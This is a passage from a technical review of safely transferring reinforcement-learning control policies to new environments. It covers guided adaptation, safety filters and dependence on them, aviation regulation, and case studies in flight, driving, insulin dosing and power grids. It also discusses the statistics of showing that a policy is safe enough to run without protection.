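In simulated traffic, SRATRL had an average crash rate of 1.3%, compared with 5.3% for PPO-Lag. It also drove faster, averaging 21.7 metres per second against 20.3. Its safety advantage was much smaller in recorded traffic, where its crash rate was only one percentage point lower than that of the fine-tuned source policy. Some of the crashes in recorded traffic may have happened only because the other vehicles followed recorded paths and could not react to the agent's car.

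These rates describe the finished policies, not the adaptation period. Huang and colleagues report that SRATRL's crash rate also stayed low during training, but they do not give the total number of crashes, so its total harm $H$ is unknown.

In medium traffic, adaptation made the car about 16% faster and reduced its safety cost from 0.25 to 0.11. However, the fully trained student crashed at least as often as the teacher did on its own, so an operator who cared only about crashes could have left the teacher in control.

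In medium traffic, SRATRL's crash rate rose from 1% to 2% without the change to value estimates, to 5% without reweighting, and to 6% when a fixed intervention rule replaced the adjustable threshold. With all three modifications combined, it reached 39%, far worse than PPO-Lag, which had no teacher. A safe teacher can evidently produce a dangerous student if the student learns badly from the teacher's data.

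### Learning from the guide's actions

A student that learns mostly from a guide's experience rarely sees the results of its own actions, so it rarely tests its value estimates for the actions it prefers. When Yang and colleagues let only the guide act in the target environment, training was safe, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and effective. When only the student acted, it eventually learned such a policy but broke the safety limit early in training.

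Reweighting reduces this mismatch. Yang and colleagues use the same ratio as SRATRL and keep it between 0.1 and 2 so that no single example dominates. However, the ratio is smallest when the guide takes an action that the student would almost never choose, which may be the correction the student needs. The penalty for actions the guide would avoid partly compensates for this, since it also applies to the student's own experience.

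Another approach is to treat the guide as part of the environment and record the action that the student proposed. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation, which D2MAV-A uses, can then train without a correction for the guide's choices. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents with and without systems that override unsafe actions. Algorithms like proximal policy optimisation benefited more from training with these systems than algorithms that learn from stored experience did.

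But recording the proposed action creates a different problem, which *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose a student proposes to accelerate hard towards an obstacle, and the guide brakes instead. The result would have been the same if the student had proposed to accelerate gently, so the student cannot learn from it which proposal was more dangerous.

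Their system, AutoSafe, blends the two actions as RL-AR does, so the student's action still affects the result unless the guide has all the weight. The blend also reduces exploration near danger. If the guide has 80% of the weight, for example, random variation in the student's action has a fifth of its usual effect. AutoSafe was about as safe as standard filters in simulation, and the researchers also used it to train a real cart to balance a pole.

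AutoSafe sets the weight from the current level of danger, so the guide regains control whenever danger returns, while in RL-AR a state's weight can fall to zero and stay there as long as the learner's value estimates favour it. AutoSafe's method is therefore safer if those estimates are wrong, but it relies on an accurate measure of danger.

### Students that depend on the guide

A student that a guide keeps safe during training may still be unsafe without it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, EGPO stayed within the safety limit throughout training while its expert was available, but the student it produced was unsafe alone. The student from guided safe exploration was safe alone, which the researchers attribute to the reward for imitating the guide. Hamilton and colleagues tested their agents with the protection on and off, and concluded that training with it always carries a risk that the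 agent will come to depend on it.

SRATRL may encourage the student to depend on the teacher because the teacher keeps control until the end of the episode. The student can learn to avoid short gaps but gets little practice recovering from them. Huang and colleagues suggest that handing control back within an episode could make the student more independent.

Developers can also keep the protection permanently. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that dependence on a safety filter is not a problem if the filter stays on after training. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots use the same filter in training and deployment, and the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. Keeping the filter is reasonable if it remains reliable in the target environment. If the protection is temporary, developers have to test the student without it before calling the student fully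 adapted.

### When the guide is unsafe in the target

All three systems depend on the guide being safe in the target environment. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that meets the cost limit in the source also meets the one in the target, provided that the actions are the same and the target's limit is no stricter. The proof depends mainly on a further assumption that the information the guide ignores, such as the location of the goal, does not affect its expected safety cost. In their tests, the target added a goal but kept the same hazards and physics, so the results do not show what happens when those change.

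Tian and colleagues tested this by varying how quickly a simulated patient's body cleared insulin and how quickly the insulin's effect wore off. Failures occurred only when both rates were at most about three-eighths of the values the safe controller assumed. In the worst cases, all of the first 100 episodes failed. The safe controller caused these failures because its model was wrong.

RL-AR could recover from such a bad controller. The early failures quickly lowered the controller's weight, and the learner took over. That is useful in a simulator, but a real patient might not survive those failures.

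Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the combined policy's return can differ from the teacher's, but it offers little reassurance. With their discount factor of 0.99 and five possible actions, the limit is wider than the range of possible returns unless the teacher is in control for at least 99.4% of the disagreement between the two policies. That is unlikely when the teacher controls only about 5% of steps. The limit also applies to return, not safety, and a combined policy that stayed close to an unsafe teacher would be unsafe too.

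The aircraft network that Guo and colleagues transferred would be a poor guide, since it was unsafe in new sectors. A guide also has to be safe in the situations where it takes over, which may be worse than any it would reach by itself. A controller that keeps aircraft well apart from the start may have no way to separate two aircraft that a student has already brought too close together. Developers should test the guide from states that poorly performing students reach, as well as from ordinary starting positions.

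### Combining several source policies

An operator with policies from several source environments might not know which would best guide the agent. Zhang, Wu and Boulet (2023), in *Adaptive Aggregation for Safety-Critical Control*, train an attention network to weight each policy's action according to the current state. They add another network that learns the target task from scratch, so the system can still learn the task if none of the source policies is useful.

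A simulated robot had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. After 250,000 steps, it earned a reward of 156 with four good source policies, 85 with four weak ones and 86 with none, so the weak policies did little harm but didn't help. The number of policies mattered less than their quality, since the reward was 127 with one randomly chosen policy, 135 with four and 137 with ten.

These results show how fast the robot learned, but not that combining policies made it safer. The system had fewer safety violations than the alternatives, but it also had a separate safeguard that replaced risky actions with those of a hand-designed backup policy. In the circle task, that policy braked until the robot stopped, which an airliner cannot do in flight.

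## Transfer in practice: aviation, driving, medicine and power systems

Braking to a halt can protect a small robot, but many safety-critical systems have no such option. The protection a transfer needs also depends on how quickly harm follows an error, whether the agent can adapt in simulation, and who can intervene. In outline:

| Task | Is there a safe stop? | Time from error to harm | Can the agent adapt in simulation? | Who or what can intervene? |
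|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping airliners apart | No | Minutes | Mostly, though wind and pilots' responses vary | Controllers, pilots, TCAS |
| Flying an aircraft | No | Seconds | Mostly, but less reliably near a stall | Pilots, a backup controller |
| Driving | Usually | Seconds or less | Partly, because other road users are hard to simulate | A safety driver, automatic braking |
| Giving insulin | Only in part, because insulin keeps working after delivery stops | Minutes to hours | Partly, because patients differ | The patient, carers, doctors |
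| Running a local power network | Not without cutting off customers | Under a second to hours | Mostly, if the network model is up to date | Operators, conventional control software |

The answers can also vary within an industry. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) covers airline seat pricing and maintenance scheduling as well as aircraft separation and flight control. An airline that sets a bad fare loses some money and can change the fare the next day, so it can reasonably let a pricing agent learn while setting real fares.

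### Frozen models and models that keep learning

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both distinguish models that developers freeze before approval from models that keep learning in service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls the first kind "learned" AI and the second "learning" AI. According to slides from the FAA (2024), this distinction is one of the roadmap's guiding principles, and the FAA first released the roadmap in August 2024.

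For learned AI, the roadmap lets developers do safety assurance during design and validation, then monitor the system in service. Developers may record data in service and use it to train an updated version, but "each new version is subjected to safety assurance", the trade publication Unmanned Airspace reports. An operator could therefore collect traffic data in a new sector and retrain a separation network on it, but could not simply let the network update itself between flights.

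The FAA is warier of learning AI, which "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Its roadmap also holds the system designer and the AI developer responsible for meeting safety requirements. This responsibility is hard to meet if the model keeps changing after delivery, because its later behaviour depends on experience the developer did not choose.

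Freezing a model prevents a bad update from reaching an aircraft unchecked, but it also preserves the model's existing mistakes until the next release. Suppose a transferred policy causes one loss of separation every 100 days, and each approved update halves that rate. If retraining and approval take 180 days, the policy causes 1.8 losses before the first update and about 3.6 in total. A policy that learned in service and halved its rate every 30 days would cause 0.4 in total. However, one bad update that raised the rate to one loss per day would cancel that advantage in just over three days.

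Both problems matter less if the policy adapts in simulation before its first approval.

EASA is still developing its rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain aviation's current level of safety. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone regulation website, the proposal excludes systems that learn online and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The exclusion limits what the specifications cover but does not ban these systems.

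The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's scale of automation. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it can act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, the system operates with little or no human intervention. A network that directed airliners without a controller and kept learning while doing so would fall outside the proposed specifications for three reasons.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends its guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning. Developers can train a policy with reinforcement learning and then freeze it, so including the method does not amount to accepting learning in service.

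### What a transfer does to the safety evidence

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that safety evidence applies within a system's "declared operational domain", the set of conditions in which the system should work. For any transfer, developers can therefore check whether the target environment lies inside that domain. If it does, the existing evidence should cover it; otherwise, they need new evidence.

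Guo and colleagues trained their network in a single sector, so its domain would be very narrow. Aziz and Wei trained on routes that crossed at any angle, which would support a much broader domain. But even a domain that included every crossing angle could leave out the condition that caused an accident if it did not specify wind.

Learning in service makes safety even harder to demonstrate, because data about one version of a policy may not apply to the next. This matters most when the safety target is strict. 120magl defines an "extremely improbable" event as one that occurs less than once in a billion hours of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would require about 3 billion hours without the event. One copy of the Bluebird digital twin, running at 200 times real speed, would need about 1,700 years to simulate that many hours. Developers therefore have to combine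 tests with arguments about the design, and an update to the policy can undermine both.

Conventional design arguments don't fully apply to neural networks either. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that traditional aviation design assurance is not enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on research from 2021 to 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

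EASA's paper includes configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. If 30 aircraft each updated their own network, there would soon be 30 policies to assess. A shared network would leave only one to assess, but a bad update would affect all 30 aircraft at once.

Some methods that adapt without changing the policy's weights are harder to classify as learned or learning AI. Kwon and colleagues' shield updates its model of a robot's physics as the robot moves, and Li and colleagues' meta-learning agent updates a summary of recent experience, so both change their behaviour in service. Developers could fix the rules for these changes and test them across the declared domain, which is more manageable than testing every policy that further training might produce. DODA is a simpler case because its weights and voting rule stay fixed, though its random choices would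 still need testing.

### Preparing a simulated airliner for a faulty sensor

Transfer is difficult in flight control because a fault can change the aircraft or its instruments mid-flight, when the pilot cannot stop to retrain the controller. One option is to expose the controller to faults beforehand.

In *Enhanced Safety Through AI*, Koopman and Zammit-Mangion used a policy to control a simulated Airbus A320's engine thrust and its elevator, which pitches the nose up or down. A second agent, the "Gremlin", tampered with the sensor that measures angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The Gremlin could shift the reading by up to 10 degrees either way and received a reward for causing a stall.

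The policy first learned to fly without interference, then trained against the Gremlin. Dangerously high angles became common again, and the policy needed about 150 rounds of training to overcome them. Each round contained 256 two-minute flights, so this took about 1,280 hours of flying, which nobody could safely repeat in a real airliner.

The researchers then put the aircraft into stalls at four altitudes and tested how well each policy recovered. These are the results for the policy that had never trained against the Gremlin:

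| Angle-of-attack sensor | Time above 15 degrees | Regained target airspeed | Regained target altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5 seconds | 100% | 32% |
| Randomly varying error | 0.7 seconds | 90% | 18% |
| Reading drifts down | 35 seconds | 0% | 16% |
| Reading drifts up | 36 seconds | 0% | 16% |

The policy performed fairly well with random errors, although its control movements became erratic. A steady drift in the readings was far more dangerous and, in one example, led to a second stall. The policy trained against the Gremlin recovered about equally well with and without the faults, apparently by relying on its other instruments.

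This is good evidence that developers can prepare a policy for a specific fault in simulation. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen faults, because the tests interfered with the same sensor the Gremlin had attacked during training. *Learning Aerodynamics and Instrument behavior to Fly in Dangerous Conditions* reports a broader result, also in simulation, in which an agent trained on basic flying tasks performed well on diverse failures, with and without fine-tuning.

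A shield would not necessarily have helped with the faulty sensor. Suppose a shield blocks any command that would raise the angle of attack above 15 degrees. If the sensor reads 10 degrees too low, it shows 10 degrees when the true angle is 20, and the shield permits a command that deepens the stall. The shield needs an independent measurement or a way to detect that the instruments disagree.

The experiment also exposed limits of training in a simulator. In early tests, the policy learned to fly just below the angle at which the wing stalls, because the simulator did not penalize this. If the simulated stall angle were slightly wrong, flying this close to it could be disastrous in a real aircraft. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion added a reward for keeping the angle lower. They also had to discourage rapid control movements, which had little effect on the original reward. The simulation did not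 model angles above 30 degrees, so the policy could not learn to recover from them.

### Adjusting a flight controller online

A controller can also keep learning during the flight. In *Deep-RL-based Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control*, Beňo combined a policy trained offline with a method that adjusts it at every step. Without this adjustment, a simulated drone that had learned to hover at a set position failed to do so when it carried extra weight or when a small constant force pushed on it. In both cases it first tried to come to rest, as it should, but its performance then deteriorated and it missed the position completely. A test of only a few seconds might not have revealed the problem.

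Ordinary fine-tuning was risky because it relied on value estimates from the original training. These estimates can be almost arbitrary in states the policy rarely visited, and a change in the drone's physics may push the drone into those states. Beňo observed that online learning could then damage the existing policy, much as in the experiments on offline-to-online learning. The learning also had no natural stopping point.

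His alternative keeps a frozen copy of the policy as a reference and adjusts a second copy:

1. The frozen copy chooses an action, and the original simulator predicts where that action would take the drone.
2. A simple model, fitted to the drone's recent movements, predicts where the second copy's action will actually take it.
3. An update changes the second copy to bring the two predictions closer together.

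The simple model describes how changes in the drone's state, $\Delta x$, depend on the previous change and on the change in control, $\Delta u$:

$$\Delta x_{t+1} \approx F\,\Delta x_t + G\,\Delta u_t$$

The system estimates $F$ and $G$ from the latest data. Suppose the original simulator predicts a climb of 0.5 metres per second, but the model predicts only 0.3 because the drone is now heavier. If more thrust increases the climb according to $G$, the update raises the thrust. The method is meant to restore the motion the policy produced in training without having to learn a new value for every state.

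This works only if the drone can still follow the original path. A slightly heavier drone may just need more thrust, but one that has lost a motor may need to fly differently. In that case, the frozen copy would keep setting targets that the drone cannot reach.

Beňo could not demonstrate the correction on the simulated drone because the estimates of $F$ and $G$ were too unreliable. A drone that hovers steadily barely changes its controls, so its data contain little information about what the controls do. For example, suppose one unit of thrust adds 2 metres per second to the climb rate. If thrust increases by 0.01 units, the climb rate should rise by 0.02 metres per second, but a measurement error of 0.03 could make it appear to fall. The estimated effect of thrust would then be negative, and the update would push the policy in the wrong direction. If thrust increased by 0.5 units, the same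 error would hardly matter.

Varying the target position would make the drone move enough to produce better data. An airliner could similarly make small control movements in flight, but this is a form of exploration and would need its own safety limits. Beňo also recommends pausing updates to the model when the estimates are unreliable, which avoids some bad updates but delays adaptation.

He therefore tested the correction on a simulated pendulum, where it helped the policy bring the pendulum upright under moderately different physics. The pendulum has three state variables, compared with 13 for a full drone model, so this result does not show that the method can fly an aircraft.

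Even if it could, the correction would not make the drone safer immediately. The two copies of the policy are identical at first, so the drone would start with the same mistakes it would make uncorrected. A pilot or backup controller would have to protect the drone until the updates took effect.

### Who can take over from an aircraft policy?

Human intervention is more realistic in air traffic control than in stall recovery because there is more time. Suppose a controller needs 30 seconds to understand a conflict, and another minute passes before the pilots receive new instructions and begin to turn. At 450 knots, each aircraft covers about 11 nautical miles in those 90 seconds. The agent would have to alert the controller well before the conflict occurs, and the controller would need to know what the agent had already tried.

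EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person also needs suitable training, alerts, and a workable way to override the system and recover from its mistakes. People may trust an automated system too much or too little. A controller may be slow to notice a rare mistake if the agent is nearly always right, or may ignore a real alarm if the agent constantly raises false ones.

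At Level 3, there may be nobody watching. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's draft concept paper, describes two substitutes for continuous supervision. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert, while in delegated oversight an independent system does the monitoring. Delegated oversight resembles run-time assurance, so it has the same difficulty after a transfer, when the monitor must recognise danger in the new environment.

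The essay also mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal operations to collect data, much like the Bluebird trial with live flight information. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, the Bluebird project has already trained a reinforcement learning agent in its digital twin.

### Driving in a new town

A car can usually stop, but a mistake can cause a crash within a second.

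In *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Uddin, Raza and colleagues studied transfer between towns in the driving simulator CARLA. Their policy controlled the steering, throttle and brakes. They trained it in one town at night, in heavy rain and fog, for 500,000 steps, or about seven hours of driving.

During training, the policy explored less when its observations were unclear or when the estimates from several value networks differed. For transfer, the researchers trained it to keep three things similar across towns: its action probabilities, the road users it paid most attention to, and its uncertainty levels. They also used a form of meta-learning to speed up adaptation.

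This assumes that the old behaviour is still appropriate. Preserving the policy's habits probably makes sense if the new town has different junctions but similar traffic, but its old braking habits could be dangerous if the roads are more slippery.

In one new town, the policy reached its goal in every test without further training and had no collisions. Uddin and colleagues do not give the distance driven. If it was 100 kilometres, having no collisions would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03 per kilometre.

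In another town, the full method succeeded in 85% of episodes, compared with 72% for the weakest version tested. It had 0.005 collisions per kilometre, which would mean 75 collisions a year for a car driven 15,000 kilometres annually. The simulated weather may explain part of the collision rate, but the policy was clearly not ready to drive without protection.

The method's transfer steps seem to have improved performance more than safety. Without the step that keeps behaviour similar across towns, the overall driving score fell from 214 to 194, but the collision rate stayed at 0.006 per kilometre. Removing the set of value networks raised the collision rate to 0.009, so caution during training mattered more for collisions than the transfer technique did.

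The driving scores are hard to interpret, so the collision rates are a better guide to safety. In the original town and the new town with no collisions, the driving score equals the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a score for avoiding infractions, so it cannot exceed 100. The same calculation would give about 79 in the other new town, but the published score there is 214.

After training, the car also runs without the value networks, to save computing time. It still receives estimates of how noisy its observations are, but it can no longer use disagreement between the value networks to detect an unfamiliar situation. Keeping those networks running would be useful when a car first enters a new town, even if they were only used to alert the person supervising it. Uddin and colleagues leave transfer to real cars for future work.

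On public roads, a safety driver can provide immediate protection by watching the car and taking over when necessary. This works best for errors that develop slowly, such as approaching a red light too fast. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react at 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels 21 metres before it starts braking. That may be acceptable if the light is 60 metres away, but the driver will probably be too late if the car suddenly swerves towards a cyclist one metre to its side.

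Staying attentive is also hard for the safety driver. A car that makes one serious error every 200 kilometres, at an average speed of 30 kilometres per hour, would drive for about 6 hours and 40 minutes between errors. The safety driver might have to watch a whole shift of uneventful driving and then react within a second. Automatic braking can help because it does not depend on the driver's attention, but it must also work on the new town's roads and in its weather.

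Stopping is not always safe, for example when a car halts in a fast lane or on a railway crossing. Developers need to specify where the car can stop and how it will get there, and they should check both before moving it to a new town.

### Insulin and power networks

An insulin controller makes decisions more slowly than a car, but its mistakes are harder to undo. Suppose it gives 2 units too much, and half of the remaining effect wears off each hour. If an alarm stops the pump after one hour, 1 unit's worth of the excess has yet to act. The patient may also need sugar, and may be asleep when the alarm sounds. A safety mechanism therefore has to account for insulin already given, because checking only the current glucose level would catch the mistake too late.

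Each patient is also a new target environment. Developers can train a controller on many simulated patients, but they cannot know how closely the next real patient will resemble them. If an episode lasted one day, learning from that patient for 100 episodes would take more than three months, and every failure would affect the same person. A gradual handover from a trusted controller, as in the RL-AR simulations, protects the patient from the start only if that controller's model of the patient is accurate enough. Doctors would need to check the model against the patient's data before relying on the controller as the fallback.

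Power networks often have a better fallback. An operator has to keep a neighbourhood's electricity on when an agent is uncertain, and can do so by returning control to conventional software. Some decisions also leave enough time to calculate their effects first. A check based on the network's wiring and expected demand can then reject an agent's proposed setting if it would overload a cable.

Small error rates matter when an agent makes decisions often. Suppose an agent chooses settings every 15 minutes, 2% of the situations it meets are critical, and its monitor misses 5% of those. It will miss about one critical situation every ten days. The fallback will not activate in those situations unless another check triggers it.

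The check that predicts voltage needs an accurate model of the target network. If the model omits a newly connected solar farm, it may predict a safe voltage when the real voltage will be too high. Operators can reduce this risk by comparing the model's predictions with measurements while the old controller is still in use, and again whenever they connect major new equipment. Faults that develop in a fraction of a second still require automatic protection, because no operator could respond in time.

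## Deciding when adaptation is complete

Temporary protection costs money, limits performance or both, so operators will want to know when a transferred policy no longer needs it. It is tempting to remove the protection once the learning curve levels off. But three separate claims are easily confused here:

- The reward has converged, meaning that further training no longer raises it.
- Failures are rare while the protection is on.
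- Failures are rare while the protection is off.

An agent has fully adapted only if it rarely fails with the protection off. A level learning curve is evidence only that the reward has converged. In a gridworld test from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield settled at a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. Rare failures are also hard to see on a graph of the average score. If two aircraft lose separation in one of every 20 episodes, the average is still 29.9 out of 30.

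### What 150 clean episodes show

Brittain and colleagues used a stricter convergence test for D2MAV-A than requiring the learning curve to level off. A network had to average 30 out of 30 over 150 episodes, which means completing 150 consecutive episodes without a loss of separation. Their transferred network passed after 908 episodes.

If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

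$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that if the true rate were above such a limit, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. The probability that the true rate is below the limit also depends on what the assessor believed before the test, so it need not be 95%.

It is safer to calculate the limit from the 150 episodes, which gives 2% per episode, than from the 4,500 aircraft in them, which gives 0.07% per aircraft. Aircraft in the same episode share the same traffic and run the same network, so their results are not independent.

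Even 2% is too optimistic, because the test stops at the first clean window. A policy that never improved and failed in 2% of episodes would eventually pass by luck. The expected wait is

$$\frac{0.98^{-150} - 1}{0.02} \approx 985 \text{ episodes}$$

which is close to the 908 that the transferred network took. The network may have been much safer than this, but the convergence test cannot establish that. A policy stuck at a 1% failure rate would pass after about 350 episodes on average, and one stuck at 5% after about 44,000.

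The policy was updated after every 30 episodes, so the window also covered at least five versions of it. The newest version flew at most 30 of the episodes, and the limit for 30 episodes is about 10%. The window included three sector layouts with about 50 episodes each, so the limit for any one layout is about 6%.

Brittain and colleagues ran a better test on the networks they had trained separately in sectors A, B and C, freezing the weights and running 200 new episodes in each sector. The networks for B and C had no losses of separation, which gives a 95% upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate per episode. The network for A had a mean score of 29.99 with a standard deviation of 0.141, which matches one episode scoring 28 and the other 199 scoring 30. It had passed the convergence test but still had a loss of separation. With one failure in $n$ episodes, the upper limit is about $4.7/n$,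 or 2.4% here. They did not report testing the transferred network with frozen weights.

Additional episodes provide less evidence if they resemble one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that when a cautious assessor does not assume independence, confidence grows more slowly as failure-free tests accumulate, reaches a maximum and then falls towards zero. This is likely because a very long run without failures could also result from repeating nearly the same test.

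### Comparison with aviation standards

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has a target of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from en-route mid-air collisions in each dimension of separation. Showing by counting alone that this target is met would take 600 million flight hours without a fatal accident. If each simulated aircraft spends 20 minutes in the sector, the clean window covers only 1,500 flight hours.

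Losses of separation are much more common than collisions, so the two rates are not directly comparable. If the aircraft are treated as independent, the window gives a limit of one loss per 500 flight hours. A policy at that limit would meet the target only if at most one in 400,000 losses ended in a fatal accident. ICAO requires a collision-risk model to confirm that an airspace meets the target before certain reduced separation distances can be used there.

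A closer comparison is with the rate of real losses of separation, which Rosenkrans (2014), reporting on an industry forum about airborne conflict, puts at about 150 per million flights in European airspace. If each failed episode has one loss, the 2% limit is equivalent to 667 per million flights, more than four times the European rate. The true gap is probably wider, because a real flight usually crosses several sectors.

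Showing with 95% confidence that a frozen policy meets the European figure would take 20,000 flights without a loss, or 667 episodes. This is easy in simulation, since Brittain and colleagues' computer ran 908 training episodes in 15 to 20 minutes. But a policy has to be much safer than the standard to pass reliably. A policy with half the permitted loss rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 20,000 flights without a loss, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would have a 74% chance.

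### How protection distorts the evidence

These calculations assume that the policy acts alone. With protection on, an absence of failures may be due to the protection rather than the policy. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a deliberately undertrained driving policy in four traffic scenarios. On its own, the policy caused an average of 7.0 to 28.6 collisions, depending on the scenario. With a safety filter it caused none, so someone who saw only the filtered runs could have thought the policy was fully trained.

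Suppose a shield prevents 95% of failures, and a policy completes 1,500 protected episodes without a failure. The upper limit on its failure rate is then 0.2% with the shield but 4% without it. If the shield prevents every failure, the absence of failures is no evidence about the policy.

Protection also changes the data the policy learns from, because the policy no longer experiences the results of its worst actions. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured the effect in a simulated navigation task with randomly placed obstacles. Some agents trained with a filter that corrected unsafe actions, some with a penalty for proposing such actions, and some with both. The table gives success rates over 1,000 test environments:

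| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than the agent trained with no protection. Training with the penalty as well prevented most of this dependence, but removing the filter still raised that agent's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. In the same study, a real humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter, but a few successful runs cannot rule out a failure rate of several percent.

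Hamilton and colleagues define an agent as dependent on run-time assurance if it needs that protection to behave safely and successfully. They trained ten agents in each setting and tested each one 100 times with the protection on and 100 times with it off. The success rates below are for agents that learned to dock a simulated spacecraft using proximal policy optimisation. "Predictive" protection simulates the backup controller to decide when to step in, while "fixed" protection uses a safe region defined in advance.

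| Task and protection | Penalty for interventions | Protection on | Protection off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, predictive | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D, predictive | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D, predictive | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D, predictive | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D, fixed | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D, fixed | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Dependence was common in the 2D task with predictive protection, and a penalty reduced but did not eliminate it. Results also varied between agents in the same setting that differed only in their random seeds. Developers therefore need to test the exact network they plan to deploy, since a good result for another network trained the same way is weak evidence.

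Success rates can also hide unsafe behaviour. The agents with fixed protection and no penalty seemed almost independent, docking 83% of the time without help. But they averaged about 155 speed-limit violations in episodes of about 230 steps. The penalised agents averaged about one violation in 703 steps.

### Learning from interventions

The data Hamilton and colleagues collected before turning the protection off already suggested that those violations would follow. The protection intervened 242 times per episode for the unpenalised agents and about once per episode for the penalised ones.

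Interventions can also provide a limit on the unprotected failure rate. If the protection never acts during an episode, the episode unfolds exactly as it would have without it. The policy can therefore fail without protection only in episodes where the protection would have acted or would have missed the danger:

$$f_{\text{off}} \le \Pr(\text{at least one intervention or failure with protection on})$$

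Here $f_{\text{off}}$ is the share of episodes that would include a failure without protection. The weights must stay fixed, and the policy must not receive any signal that the protection is present. If 1,000 protected episodes include no interventions or failures, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the unprotected failure rate, without anyone having to run the real system unprotected. If four of the episodes include an intervention, the limit is about 0.9%.

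The policy's true failure rate may be far lower than the rate of interventions, because protection often intervenes when the policy would have recovered. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum tests, the protection acted 37 times in 1,000 episodes. The reported averages imply that only one episode in 1,000 ended in failure when they turned it off.

Developers can narrow this gap by recording the action the policy proposed each time the shield intervened, then replaying the situation in a simulator with the shield turned off. If the shield acts in 4% of episodes, and 5% of the replays end in failure, the unprotected failure rate is about 0.2%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the simulator matches the new environment.

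The limit is useless when the protection intervenes constantly. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a pendulum experiment in which the run-time assurance system overrode the policy on 80.6% of steps, so the results mostly reflect the backup controller's behavior.

A falling intervention rate is evidence of adaptation only if the trigger for interventions stays the same and detects danger in the target environment. Operators of a shield like the one Kwon and colleagues designed should also track the shield's prediction errors. If these errors exceed the shield's margin more often than the design allows, a low intervention rate is not reassuring.

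Keeping a safety filter on permanently need not limit the policy's final performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can train under a filter, without any information about the filter, and eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. In such cases the best reason to remove a filter would be the computation it requires or doubts about its reliability.

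### A test for full adaptation

A reasonable test for removing temporary protection would work as follows:

1. Developers set the permitted failure rate and the number of test episodes in advance.
2. They freeze the weights and use the same rule for choosing actions as in service.
3. They run the policy in the target environment with protection on, and count every episode with a failure or an intervention.
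4. They test it in simulation with protection off, including from the states in which the protection had to take over. Each important condition, such as a layout or type of weather, needs enough episodes of its own.
5. If the policy passes, they withdraw the protection in stages and restore it if the failure rate exceeds the limit.

Evidence from the source environment can replace some of the new tests, but usually not many. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a worked example for self-driving vehicles in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old context replaced about 120 in the new one. The example assumed that the new context was probably no more dangerous, because adverse scenarios made up 9% of the new context and 14% of the old. Evidence from an easy sector would replace fewer tests if the network moved to a harder one.

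*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) challenges the idea that developers are being cautious if they respond to a failed test by fixing the fault, restarting the count and ignoring the earlier results. Restarting the policy's test after every failure until a clean run appears would repeat the flaw in the convergence test.

### Testing again when the policy changes

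Every update to the policy needs a new frozen test. Random tests are a slow way to find rare failures, so developers can also search for them deliberately. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, trained an adversary that controls disturbances in a simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements, and tries to make the system fail. Its reward is

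$$R = \lambda \log p(x|s) + \mathbb{1}[s' \in E]$$

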